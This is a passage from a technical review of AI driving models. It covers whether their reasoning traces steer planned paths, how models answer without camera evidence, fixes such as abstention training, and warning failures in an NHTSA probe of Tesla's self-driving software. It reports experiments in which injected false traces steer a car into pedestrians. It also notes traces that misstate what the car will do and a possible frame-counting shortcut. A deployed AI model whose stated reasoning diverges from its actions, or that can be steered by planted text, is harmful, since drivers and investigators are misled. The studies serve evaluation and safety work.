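Removing the text moved the paths planned by ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. With Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the trace moved the path hardly any more than rewording it did, but reversing the decision stated in it moved the path noticeably. This is likely because an accurate trace mostly repeats what the images already show, so the path generator loses little without it, whereas a false trace adds something new.

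In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped Alpamayo R1 from writing a trace, and its path error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres, about as much as it did under the heaviest noise. The increase may be due to the absence of any text rather than the loss of R1's reasoning, because in the test by Manalu and colleagues, replacing the trace with dots had almost no more effect than rewording it.

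Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the planned path went the way the trace indicated. When Alpamayo 1.5's trace mentioned a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its trace in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

The figure for Alpamayo probably overstates the mismatch between traces and paths. Many of its traces describe a small nudge within the lane, and on a right-hand bend, a car that nudges left still ends up to the right of its initial heading. Yu and colleagues had people judge Alpamayo 1.5's paths relative to the road, and 26 of the 100 acceptable traces did not match their paths. Of those 26 paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74.

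### Do Alpamayo 1.5's traces steer it?

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls the traces ornamental, but Nguyen and colleagues (2026) conclude that they strongly shape the model's actions. Manalu and colleagues tested the same model, as did Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*.

| Study | Setting | New trace | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path |
|---|---|---|---|
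| Chembu and colleagues | One nuScenes scene, open-loop | Five false traces, such as a red light or a turn | None visible |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Empty simulated roads, open-loop | "Stop" for a pedestrian or car that isn't there | 0.33 to 0.39 m shorter over 2 seconds |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Empty simulated road, closed-loop | The same, repeated at every step | 15 to 20 m less distance after 5.9 seconds |
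| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded events, open-loop | Decision rewritten, negated or taken from another scene | 0.48 to 0.64 m more than after rewording |
| Cercola and colleagues | 120 recorded clips, open-loop | A trace from another clip | Smallest effect on speed of any input tested |

The finding that the trace is ornamental has the least evidence, since it comes from a single scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. Chembu and colleagues replaced the trace with five false ones and checked whether the plotted paths spread apart. They repeated this with the cameras hidden, with the ego history hidden, and with both hidden. Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed together every time.

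The result with both inputs hidden is suspicious because the path generator had little else to use and should have relied more on the text. Another model, OpenREAD, did so in the same test. Either Alpamayo 1.5 ignores its trace completely, which the other studies contradict, or the false traces never reached its path generator. Chembu and colleagues describe no check that would rule out the second possibility, such as testing an edit already known to change the path. They limit their conclusion to this scene in the main text but extend it to current driving VLAs in the appendix.

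Their larger results also provide little evidence about whether a model's own trace affects its own path. Across 13 models, they found no correlation between accuracy on questions about cause and effect and the quality of planned paths. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, but had one of the lower path errors. This suggests that accuracy on these questions doesn't predict how well a model drives, though with 13 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

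The evidence from Nguyen and colleagues is stronger, because the path changed in the direction the text called for and the control with the model's own text raised no problems. Text about a clear road lengthened the open-loop path slightly, and text about an obstacle shortened it. But Alpamayo was trained on real footage, and CARLA's images look different. On one simulated suburban road, the model described speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four trials, but it finished all four with an "accelerate" trace. A model that can't interpret its images well may rely more on its text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as an upper limit.

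Manalu and colleagues avoided that problem by using recorded events in Alpamayo's own input format, and they still found an effect, at most 19.5% as large as that of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes the whole scene, whereas their edits changed one decision, and a nudge to the left instead of the right should move the path only a little. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of the driving the trace controls.

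Much of the dispute is about the size of the effect. At 8 metres per second, a car covers 16 metres in two seconds, so a path that is 0.35 metres shorter differs by about 2%, which someone looking at a plot could easily miss. Alpamayo 1.5's traces do appear to affect its path, weakly at any one step but substantially in closed-loop driving, where the effect builds up because the same false sentence recurs at every step.

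The training may have created this link. NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo 1.5 during training for matching its path to its trace. The released version of Alpamayo R1 has the same design but did not receive this training, and it shortened its path by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres in the simulated open-loop test. The two models also differ in their language model and training data, so the rewards may not fully explain the difference.

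### What the speed plan depends on

The trace seems to have little effect on whether the car brakes, which is what matters most to a passenger. Cercola and colleagues took 120 clips of ordinary driving and changed one of Alpamayo 1.5's inputs at a time. Removing the ego history moved the path along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the trace moved it least. On 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and crowds of pedestrians, ego history had about twelve times the effect of the cameras. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

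Some of this is appropriate. Without ego history, the model lacks the car's current speed, which largely determines how far the car will travel. In most ordinary clips there is nothing to brake for, so a speed plan that barely changes without the cameras isn't necessarily a fault.

The tests with obstacles are more worrying. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in CARLA, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and kept everything else the same. In these tests, 58.1% of the paths that Alpamayo 1.5 planned ran into the obstacle. The model's internal image data contained information about the obstacle, because a simple classifier could tell from that data whether one was present, with an AUROC of 0.998. Many of the paths included braking, but too late to avoid the obstacle.

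The failure persisted in closed-loop driving. In 24 reconstructed real scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed down but still hit the vehicle in 13. When the vehicle kept moving, there were no collisions.

In another test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 metres ahead. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres, and in the wrong direction. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so they present this only as supporting evidence. Still, it shows how badly a trace can mislead someone about what the car will do, since the car may drive into a hazard even when the trace correctly identifies both the hazard and the need to stop.

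The path generator can plan a stop. When Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and pushed the path towards stopping short of it, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The remaining failures all came from obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. In the 24 scenes with a stopping vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. A real car doesn't know the exact position of every obstacle, so this test helps locate the fault more than it fixes it. The model detects the obstacle, but the detection has too little influence on its speed.

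### A false trace when the cameras are poor

The trace may matter more when the images are weak. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles on the simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a trace stating that the road was clear. Without the false trace, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car, which was larger and filled the lane. Four trials per obstacle is very few, but OpenREAD showed a similar pattern, since false traces changed its path only when its cameras were hidden.

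If this holds on real roads, mud or fog would make the trace more likely to come from the language prior and the path more likely to follow the trace. The lost lead vehicle in *Lost in Fog* could be an example, although that study can't show whether the sentence contributed to the change in the path.

Developers can't avoid the problem just by weakening the link between the trace and the path. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a trace is informative when the path closely follows it, but a false sentence in the trace can then steer the car. If the path doesn't depend on the trace, false sentences can't affect the driving, but the trace no longer explains the path.

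A tester can measure how much of the harm from damaged images passes through the text by swapping the traces. The tester runs the model on clean and damaged images, saves both traces, and then plans a path from each of the four combinations of images and trace, using the same random starting point each time. Suppose the path moves by 3 metres when both the images and the trace are the damaged versions, but by only 1 metre with the damaged images and the clean trace. About 2 of the 3 metres then depend on the changed trace. If the path moves by 3 metres with either trace, the trace made no difference, and an investigator should look elsewhere for the cause of the car's behaviour.

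## Reducing unsupported answers

### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy for a model that answers without evidence is a new prompt, which requires no training and works even on models available only over the internet. Ahmed and colleagues tested two prompts on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, using their general questions with correct, wrong or all-black images.

| Prompt | Unsupported answers to black and wrong images | Refusals with the right image |
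|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Told to abstain if the image doesn't support an answer | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Told to classify the image's support before answering | 0.8% | 71.4% |

Both prompts reduce unsupported answers, but they also make the model withhold many answers to questions it has enough evidence to address. If a vehicle's cameras supplied enough evidence for 950 of every 1,000 questions and the model behaved as it did in this test, the instruction to abstain would prevent about 19 unsupported answers but also block about 346 answers to questions answerable from the images.

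*From Knowing to Abstaining* shows the same trade-off in eleven models that were asked about everyday photographs. When the researchers asked the questions directly, eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average. When the researchers asked whether each question was answerable, these models rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable ones, but also 22.8% of the answerable ones. The three closed models went from declining 16.3% of the unanswerable questions to rejecting 94.9%, but they also rejected 31.6% of the answerable ones.

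Developers can tell a driving model what is wrong with its cameras. But merely mentioning damage may make a model more often refuse to answer, so a permanent fog warning could make it too cautious on clear days. The warning should come from software that has detected a fault, and testers should check how the model responds when the warning is false.

Labeling each picture with its camera and time doesn't prevent unsupported answers on its own. Every question in DriveAnswer includes these labels, yet all five models still often answered without the evidence. A note that lists what is missing, such as "rear camera: no new image for four seconds", would probably help more.

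### Filtering the image

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied six standard filter settings to images before they reached Alpamayo R1. The settings were a bilateral filter, which smooths noise but keeps edges; two sizes of Gaussian blur; two sizes of median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood; and JPEG compression. They measured how far the path planned from damaged images deviated from the path planned from clean ones, using the same combined measure as before. On this measure, 8 metres means about 1 metre at each point of the path.

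Without a filter, the deviation averaged about 22 metres. The bilateral filter reduced it the most, by 0.7 metres, or about 9 centimetres per point. None of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The effect of filtering differed greatly between cases, which the average does not show. Filtering reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres where it had exceeded 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a vehicle shouldn't filter every image, since mild damage is far more common than severe damage.

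Chance could produce much of this pattern, however. If part of the deviation is random, cases chosen for a very large deviation will tend to have a smaller one on a second run, and cases chosen for a small deviation a larger one, even if the filter does nothing. Rerunning the same damaged images with a different random seed and no filter would show how much of the harm comes from the filter.

### Emphasising what the model attends to

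Visual evidence augmentation (VEA) uses the model's own attention to find the parts of the image that matter for a question, then emphasises them while the model answers. It requires no training. Mammen and colleagues applied it to their five models, and the table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion.

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA Bench |
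|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.4 | +1.5 | +6.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B | +1.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.3 | −2.4 | +2.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +7.4 | +5.9 | −2.0 |

Alpamayo 1.5 gained most on two sets of questions but lost on the third, STRIDE-QA Bench, where its accuracy with undamaged images fell from 9.5% to 5.4%. Mammen and colleagues attribute the loss to questions that depend on movement, because emphasising part of an image adds no information about time.

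VEA also doesn't specifically protect against damaged images. On NuScenes-QA-mini, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.0% with clean images but only from 45.1% to 48.3% under glare, so the accuracy gap between them roughly doubled. On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo answered more questions correctly with VEA, but its confidence became less reliable on all three measures. A developer who uses VEA would have to set any confidence threshold again.

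VEA usually added less than a second per question, but about 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA Bench. The longer delay may be acceptable for an engineer reviewing a log, but it is too slow for a warning to a driver. These questions all had answers, so the accuracy gains don't show whether VEA makes a model more likely to decline to answer.

### Substituting an earlier frame

Filtering cannot recover a pedestrian hidden by mud on the lens, but a frame taken before the mud arrived may show the person. Guo and Song based a repair method on this idea and called it temporal reference fill.

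The software stores the last clean frame from each camera and divides each new frame into small blocks. It flags a block if more than half of its pixels are overexposed and fewer than a fifth were before, or if the block has lost more than 65% of its texture in the stored frame. It skips the texture check for areas that were already smooth, such as sky. If the flagged area is at most a quarter of the frame, the software fills it in from the stored frame; otherwise, it normally substitutes the whole stored frame. The final version sends foggy images to a dehazing filter instead, because fog tends to affect the stored frame as well.

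Guo and Song tested this version on 599 scenes that they had not used to design it. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that led to a collision.

| Condition | AutoVLA, no repair | AutoVLA, repaired | Qwen-Drive, no repair | Qwen-Drive, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.8 | 20.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Dirt over the hazard | 25.6 | 21.5 | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| Glare over the hazard | 25.3 | 23.4 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
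| Fog | 20.8 | 20.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The improvements with dirt were statistically significant for both planners, as was Qwen-Drive's improvement with glare. The repair also worked better on dirt than ProPainter, a neural network that fills in missing parts of a video. ProPainter reached 24.2% for AutoVLA and 8.3% for Qwen-Drive. The repair takes 127 milliseconds per frame on one processor core, or about 0.4 seconds for three cameras processed one after another.

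These results probably overstate how well the repair would work in fast traffic. The stored frame was two seconds old, and the median speed in the benchmark's 691 main scenes was 1.9 metres per second, so a typical car had moved less than 4 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would have moved about 28 metres. The stored frame also gets older while the mud stays on the lens, and it can't show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera took it.

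A model that answers questions from an old frame can also give an answer that matches the image but is no longer true, such as "The crossing is empty." Guo and Song measured only planned paths, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Software that substitutes an old frame should at least record the frame's age and include it in the prompt and the log.

### Training with the evidence removed

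Training can change the behaviour itself. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* reports a training study on DriveAnswer's matched evidence pairs with two models, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of 13,215 questions, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das trained the models to give the right answer with the full set of images and to abstain with the reduced set:

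loss = ½ × [−log p(right answer | full images) − log p(abstain | reduced images)]

A lower loss is better. Suppose a model gives "moving" a probability of 0.8 with the full images and abstention a probability of 0.1 with the reduced ones. Its loss is ½ × (0.22 + 2.30), or 1.26. A model that nearly always abstains, giving abstention a probability of 0.98 and "moving" 0.02 in both conditions, has a loss of 1.97. The training therefore gives no advantage to a model that always abstains.

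The researchers also trained a version of each model to draw boxes around the objects each question depends on. They added the box loss, multiplied by 0.5, to the loss above. All figures are percentages on the 2,830 test questions.

| Model and training | Correct with evidence | Unsupported commitment | Pair success | All boxes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 67.31 | 30.42 | 44.35 | 43.18 |
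| Gemma, answers and abstentions | 81.52 | 0.42 | 81.20 | 49.58 |
| Gemma, boxes added | 82.58 | 0.64 | 82.05 | 73.00 |
| Qwen, untrained | 54.81 | 50.74 | 17.42 | 47.42 |
| Qwen, answers and abstentions | 84.17 | 1.70 | 82.86 | 43.18 |
| Qwen, boxes added | 82.86 | 1.48 | 81.70 | 72.44 |

The training almost eliminated unsupported answers. Unnecessary refusals rose with the prompts but fell with the training, from 6.54% to 2.76% for Gemma and from 11.77% to 1.66% for Qwen. The training adjusted only a small part of each model, and a trial run fitted on one consumer graphics card.

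Learning when to abstain barely helped the models locate the evidence. Qwen's boxes became slightly worse until its training included boxes as well. A developer who wants both an answer and a reliable box needs training examples of both. A further training term rewarded the models for favouring the answer more with the full images than with the reduced ones. It changed pair success by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

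Abstention training is less suitable for choosing an action. In a separate run that included DriveAnswer's driving decisions, both models with box training abstained on every decision when the input showed only one moment. With the full images, Gemma chose correctly 63.4% of the time and Qwen 75.8%, both below the 77.0% from always answering "slow". A vehicle would need another system to choose an action whenever the model abstained.

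### Could the model simply count the frames?

A shortcut may partly explain the low rate of unsupported answers. For a motion question, the full set contains pictures from several moments, and the reduced set contains pictures from only one. A model could learn to abstain whenever it receives a single moment, regardless of what the pictures show.

The researchers audited DriveAnswer for shortcuts using the run without images, in which untrained Gemma almost always abstained. That result doesn't show what a model learns from thousands of pairs in which the number of moments reveals the right response.

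The results after training are consistent with the shortcut. Without box training, both models abstained on 100% of the reduced sets for motion questions and for the other question types whose reduced sets leave out whole moments or a second camera. On spatial questions, where an image may be present but not show the relevant view, Qwen still gave an unsupported answer 4.8% of the time.

Qwen handled 100% of the cross-view question pairs correctly but placed all the required boxes in only 1% of them. It may have learned to answer "yes" whenever a second camera was present and to abstain otherwise, although it could also have recognised the object without being able to draw the boxes.

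One frame can't establish motion, so a model that always declines to answer motion questions from a single frame isn't necessarily using a shortcut. To check whether it is only counting frames, a tester can send the same frame several times with different timestamps. The model then receives the normal number of frames but no evidence of motion. A model that only counts frames will answer, whereas one that compares them should decline because nothing in the scene has changed. The tester can also supply several real frames in which another vehicle hides the object in question.

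### Teaching a model to reject the wrong image

Training on missing views may not help when the car's software sends a black frame or an old one. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on these kinds of input, but with general and medical images.

They trace the problem to ordinary training. For the best possible model and the best possible model that ignores the image,

extra loss from ignoring the image = I(answer; image | question)

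The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. It is small when one answer is usually right. If 95% of vehicles are going ahead and the rest are split evenly between left and right turns, ignoring the image raises the loss by at most 0.23 nats. If only half are going ahead, the increase can reach 1.04 nats. Training on a driving dataset with lopsided answers therefore does little to make a model use its cameras. Ordinary training also includes no missing images, so it doesn't teach the model to decline to answer when an image is missing.

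They first train the layer between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. They then train the language model on every question four times, with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject, and a wrong image from another subject. The model should decline to answer in the last three cases.

Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for images from another subject, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for images from the same subject. Refusals with the correct image rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%.

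The remaining errors were most common with chest X-rays and other radiographs, which look much alike. Street scenes also look alike, so an image of the wrong street may be just as hard to reject.

Training examples matter a lot. The next table shows the effect of training Qwen on different kinds of images, without the matching stage. The middle three columns give the percentage of unsupported answers.

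| Images used in training | Black | Wrong, same subject | Wrong, other subject | Refusals with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and black | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Training only on the right images raised accuracy on those images but made the model answer almost anything. A developer who trains a general model on ordinary driving questions could therefore cause the same problem without noticing. Adding black frames to the training data would then help the model pass a no-image test, but it would still describe the wrong street. Teaching refusal with unanswerable questions about the right images wasn't enough either, as the overall rate of unsupported answers was still 77.3%.

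Developers can adjust the balance between unnecessary refusals and unsupported answers afterwards by making the first token of a refusal more or less likely. In one run, this cut unnecessary refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from about 6% to 10.3%.

The trained models also refused to answer more often when images were damaged in ways not included in their training. In one run, refusals rose from 29.2% to 63.0% as Ahmed and colleagues blurred the right image. This is encouraging for dirty lenses, but the refusals are useful only if they are for questions that the blur has made unanswerable.

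### Reading and changing signals inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, may contain information about missing evidence that its answer doesn't reflect. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find such information in two models. They labelled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they compared reworded versions of the same question that led to different labels.

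Probes on activations from the models' main layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 45% to 67% for a classifier given only the text. A probe that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached up to 97% on these pairs, but the labels also came from comparing the two conditions, which makes the result less impressive. This probe also requires running the model twice, and a developer who does that could compare the two answers directly.

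The label is also unreliable for a single response, because the answers can match even when the model used the picture. When Ahmed and colleagues tried the method as a detector on their own questions, unsupported answers remained for 13.1% of the black and wrong images, compared with 6.4% for a model trained to decline.

Rep2Act, the method in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trains the model to act on its internal signal of whether a question is answerable. The model must first output a single letter for "answerable" or "unanswerable", then its reasons, then an answer or a refusal. One part of the training loss trains the model to base the letter on the layers that best separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Another trains it to keep the rest of the response consistent with the letter.

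On 300 test questions, half of them unanswerable, a model that always answered would have scored 50%. Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain from 56.7% to 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model. An earlier attempt that only adjusted the internal signal made almost no difference, so strengthening a signal found with a probe doesn't necessarily change the answer.

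Feature steering changes the activations while the model runs, without retraining it:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The steering direction might be the average difference between the activations for supported and unsupported answers. Steering too strongly could make the model refuse everything or write nonsense. Mammen and colleagues mention two methods of this kind, VTI and Activation Steering Decoding, but tested only VEA on driving questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not test steering, and neither their probes nor the main Rep2Act experiments used driving scenes. For now, these are methods to try on a driving model after the training methods above.

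### Checks while the vehicle is driving

The detector in Guo and Song's repair can also serve as a blocked-camera alarm, with no change to the model. On average it flagged 67% of the frame in fog and 33% with dirt on the lens, but it didn't flag rain. It also flagged a small area in most clean frames, so an alarm should depend on how much of the frame is affected. Dirt that builds up slowly could go undetected, because the software may keep accepting slightly dirtier frames as the new clean reference.

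Another check scores how well the image matches the question and blocks the answer if the score is too low. Ahmed and colleagues built one with SigLIP, a separate model that compares images with text. It cut Qwen's unsupported answers to 6.0%, the same rate as training achieved, with slightly fewer unnecessary refusals. But the trained model correctly answered 45.4% of questions paired with the right image, compared with 38.4% for the original model used with the SigLIP check. In driving, a question like "What is the car ahead doing?" matches almost any street, so this check would probably miss an old frame. Comparing the time stamps of successive frames is a simpler and more reliable way to catch old frames.

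For a VLA, software can check whether the planned path matches the reasoning trace. For example, it can flag a path that speeds up when the trace is "slow down for the pedestrian." The software can also watch for sudden changes between successive traces, or use a small classifier trained to predict large path changes from the trace. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest these last two checks in *Lost in Fog* but did not test them.

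Agreement between the trace and the path doesn't show that the trace is true, because both can come from the same bad image. Suppose mud on the lens hides a stopped car, the trace is "keep speed because the lane is clear", and the path keeps speed. The trace and path agree, but the vehicle is about to hit the stopped car. Linking the path more closely to the trace would make them agree more often without making either more accurate.

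Checking whether a model's answer is true requires evidence from a source other than the image it used. If the model reports a stopped car, radar could detect the car, or a separate detector could find it through another camera. Radar can confirm that an object is there but not that it is a pedestrian, so the software should record which part of the answer it has confirmed.

### A regression test for a new model version

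A regression test checks whether a new version has lost something that the old version could do. The number of scenes in the test matters more than the number of questions, because questions from the same scene are not independent. DriveAnswer has 2,830 test questions from 38 scenes. The 95% range for the pair success of Gemma with box training was 7.6 points wide, but it would have been about 2.8 points wide if the questions were independent. The 2,830 questions therefore give only about as precise a result as 400 independent ones.

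Fewer questions from more scenes would be better value. If questions from the same scene are as similar as they are in DriveAnswer, 2,000 questions from 200 scenes are worth about 1,140 independent ones. The factor of 2,000 / 1,140, or about 1.75, is called the design effect, D. For a measured error rate p on n questions, the upper end of the 95% range is roughly

upper limit = p + 1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) / n)

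Suppose a developer collects 2,000 questions from 200 scenes not used in training. Each question is about one identifiable object, and three questions per scene are about motion. Before testing, the developer sets a threshold for each error rate and decides that the new version passes only if the rate's upper limit is below that threshold. The thresholds and results here are invented, and a real developer would base the thresholds on how much harm each mistake could cause.

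| Check | Questions | Error rate | Upper limit | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with the full images | 2,000 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 5% | Pass |
| Answers with a required view or moment missing | 2,000 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5% | Pass |
| Answers with black frames | 2,000 | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | Pass |
| Answers with images of another street | 2,000 | 7.5% | 9.0% | 10% | Pass |
| Answers with dirt over the object in every frame | 2,000 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 5% | Pass |
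| Refuses with the same dirt elsewhere | 2,000 | 4.5% | 5.7% | 8% | Pass |
| Answers motion questions with one frame repeated | 600 | 40.0% | 44.2% | 5% | Fail |

The formula doesn't work when there are no errors, so the upper limit for black frames is 3 divided by the number of independent questions, or 3 / 1,140. The margins are fairly tight. If the model had answered 4.0% of the questions with a view or moment missing, the upper limit would have been 5.1% and the new version would have failed that check too.

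The developer also compares the old and new versions' accuracy with the full images. Running both versions on the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. On DriveAnswer, the uncertainty was about 3.8 points either way for one version of Gemma, but 0.9 points for the difference between two similar versions. Suppose 100 answers go from right to wrong in the new version and 84 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 0.8 points, and with the design effect included, the 95% range for the change runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.0. If the developer has decided to accept a loss of up to 3 points, the new version passes.

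The whole test takes 12,600 answers per version. At one second each, both versions together need seven hours.

The new version declines nearly all questions when a view or moment is missing, but it answers 40% of the motion questions when copies of one frame fill the gap. It has probably learned to count frames, which changes how the developer should read the second row of the table. The developer could add repeated frames to the training data, with abstention as the right response, and retrain the model. The next test should use new scenes, because the developer has already used these to decide how to change the model.

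## Deciding what a driving explanation can be used for

The right thresholds for a regression test depend on what people will do with the model's answers. A passenger wondering why the car has stopped can tolerate an occasional wrong reason, but the same mistake could lead a crash investigator to examine the wrong component. Driving explanations have four main uses: reassuring passengers, alerting a driver or remote operator, reconstructing crashes, and supporting a vehicle's approval.

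### Reassuring a passenger

An ungrounded explanation can reassure a passenger as well as a grounded one, as long as the passenger doesn't notice a mistake. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured the effect of mistakes that are easy to notice. They built 27 driving scenes in the CARLA simulator, from overtaking a cyclist to stopping for a pedestrian who jumps into the road. Each scene had three versions, which differed only in the explanation the car gave on the dashboard and in the audio.

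In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the correct action but named a cyclist as the reason, and a third wrongly described the car as merging right because of a cyclist. Each of the 232 participants watched all three versions of nine scenes. After each video, they rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control themselves.

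| Response | Action and reason right | Only the reason wrong | Action and reason wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People thought the car drove worse when its explanation was wrong, although the driving hadn't changed. A wrong reason alone produced almost two thirds of the fall in confidence. When the stated action was also wrong, confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if that action would have caused an accident.

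These participants had a clear view of the road, so they could compare the explanation with what was happening. A correct guess would have passed that comparison. Suppose a model with blocked cameras always gives the most common reason for braking and is right 80% of the time. If passengers respond to each explanation as they did in this experiment, their average comfort will be 0.8 × 4.59 + 0.2 × 3.48, or 4.37. That is only 0.22 points below the 4.59 for explanations that are always right, even though none of the reasons came from the cameras. A developer therefore can't use passengers' trust as evidence that the explanations are grounded in camera input.

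Some passengers may not notice the mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues cite research outside driving in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong. They expected driving errors to be easier to catch because most people know what a pedestrian looks like. But a passenger who is looking at a phone, or reading about a vehicle behind the car, can't easily catch an error either.

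The experiment has other limits. Every video came with an explanation, so the results don't show whether even an accurate explanation reassures people more than no explanation. Each participant saw both the right and wrong explanations for the same scene, which probably made the errors more obvious than they would be on a single trip. The participants were young, averaging 23.6 years old, and were in no danger while watching the videos.

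With the risk of harm held constant, each extra point of driving difficulty raised the share of people willing to rely on the car by about 6 percentage points. Fog and darkness make driving harder for people and also degrade camera images. Developers whose cars drive in bad weather should therefore worry that passengers may be most willing to rely on the car when its explanations are least reliable.

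A developer can make explanations safer for passengers by taking the action and the reason from different sources. The display can get the action, such as braking, from the car's brake and steering commands, without a language model. The language model should supply the reason only if tests show that it changes or withdraws the reason when something covers the object it names. If the camera input is too poor to support a reason, "Slowing down, front camera blocked" is more useful than a guess about a pedestrian.

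The developer should then test whether passengers' trust depends on how well the car drives. The test should include some rides with poor driving and fluent explanations, and some with no explanations. If passengers are as comfortable on the poorly driven rides as on the good ones, the explanations are harmful.

### Alerting a driver or remote operator

A driver who reads "the lane ahead is clear" has less reason to take over. If sun glare has blinded the front camera and the model produced that sentence from its language prior, the explanation is worse than none because it replaces the warning the driver needed.

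The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating a similar failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. The investigation concerns whether the system detects degraded cameras and warns the driver, not language explanations.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. By then the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) describes the problem as a failure of FSD's detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

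The count of nine crashes may be too low. NHTSA learned of two from the manufacturer and seven from the media or through its standing general order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. Electrek reports that Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes.

A warning can fail even if the software detects the fault. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, relaying Electrek in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), reports that the investigation also covers a 2024 change to FSD's degradation alert. Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message.

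Better detection may not be enough either. Tesla has updated FSD to deal with poor visibility, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

Timing matters as much as detection. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about FSD's possible failure to alert drivers early enough for them to respond. If a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour in fog with 100 metres of visibility, a system that gives no warning until a stopped car comes into view leaves the driver at most 3.6 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The system therefore has to warn the driver about the fog itself, before an obstacle comes into view.

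A large model may be too slow to warn the driver of a camera failure in time. In *Lost in Fog*, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds to process each sample on a data-centre processor. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels at least 220 metres in that time. Models built for vehicles run faster, but a tester should still measure the whole delay, from when the camera fails to when the driver gets the warning.

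All this favours a simple detector that checks the cameras directly and can sound an alarm without the language model. The language model can add detail, but it shouldn't be able to contradict the alarm, so the software should block its statements about any view that the detector has flagged. Otherwise, a driver could see a warning light while a voice says the lane is clear, and would have to decide which to believe.

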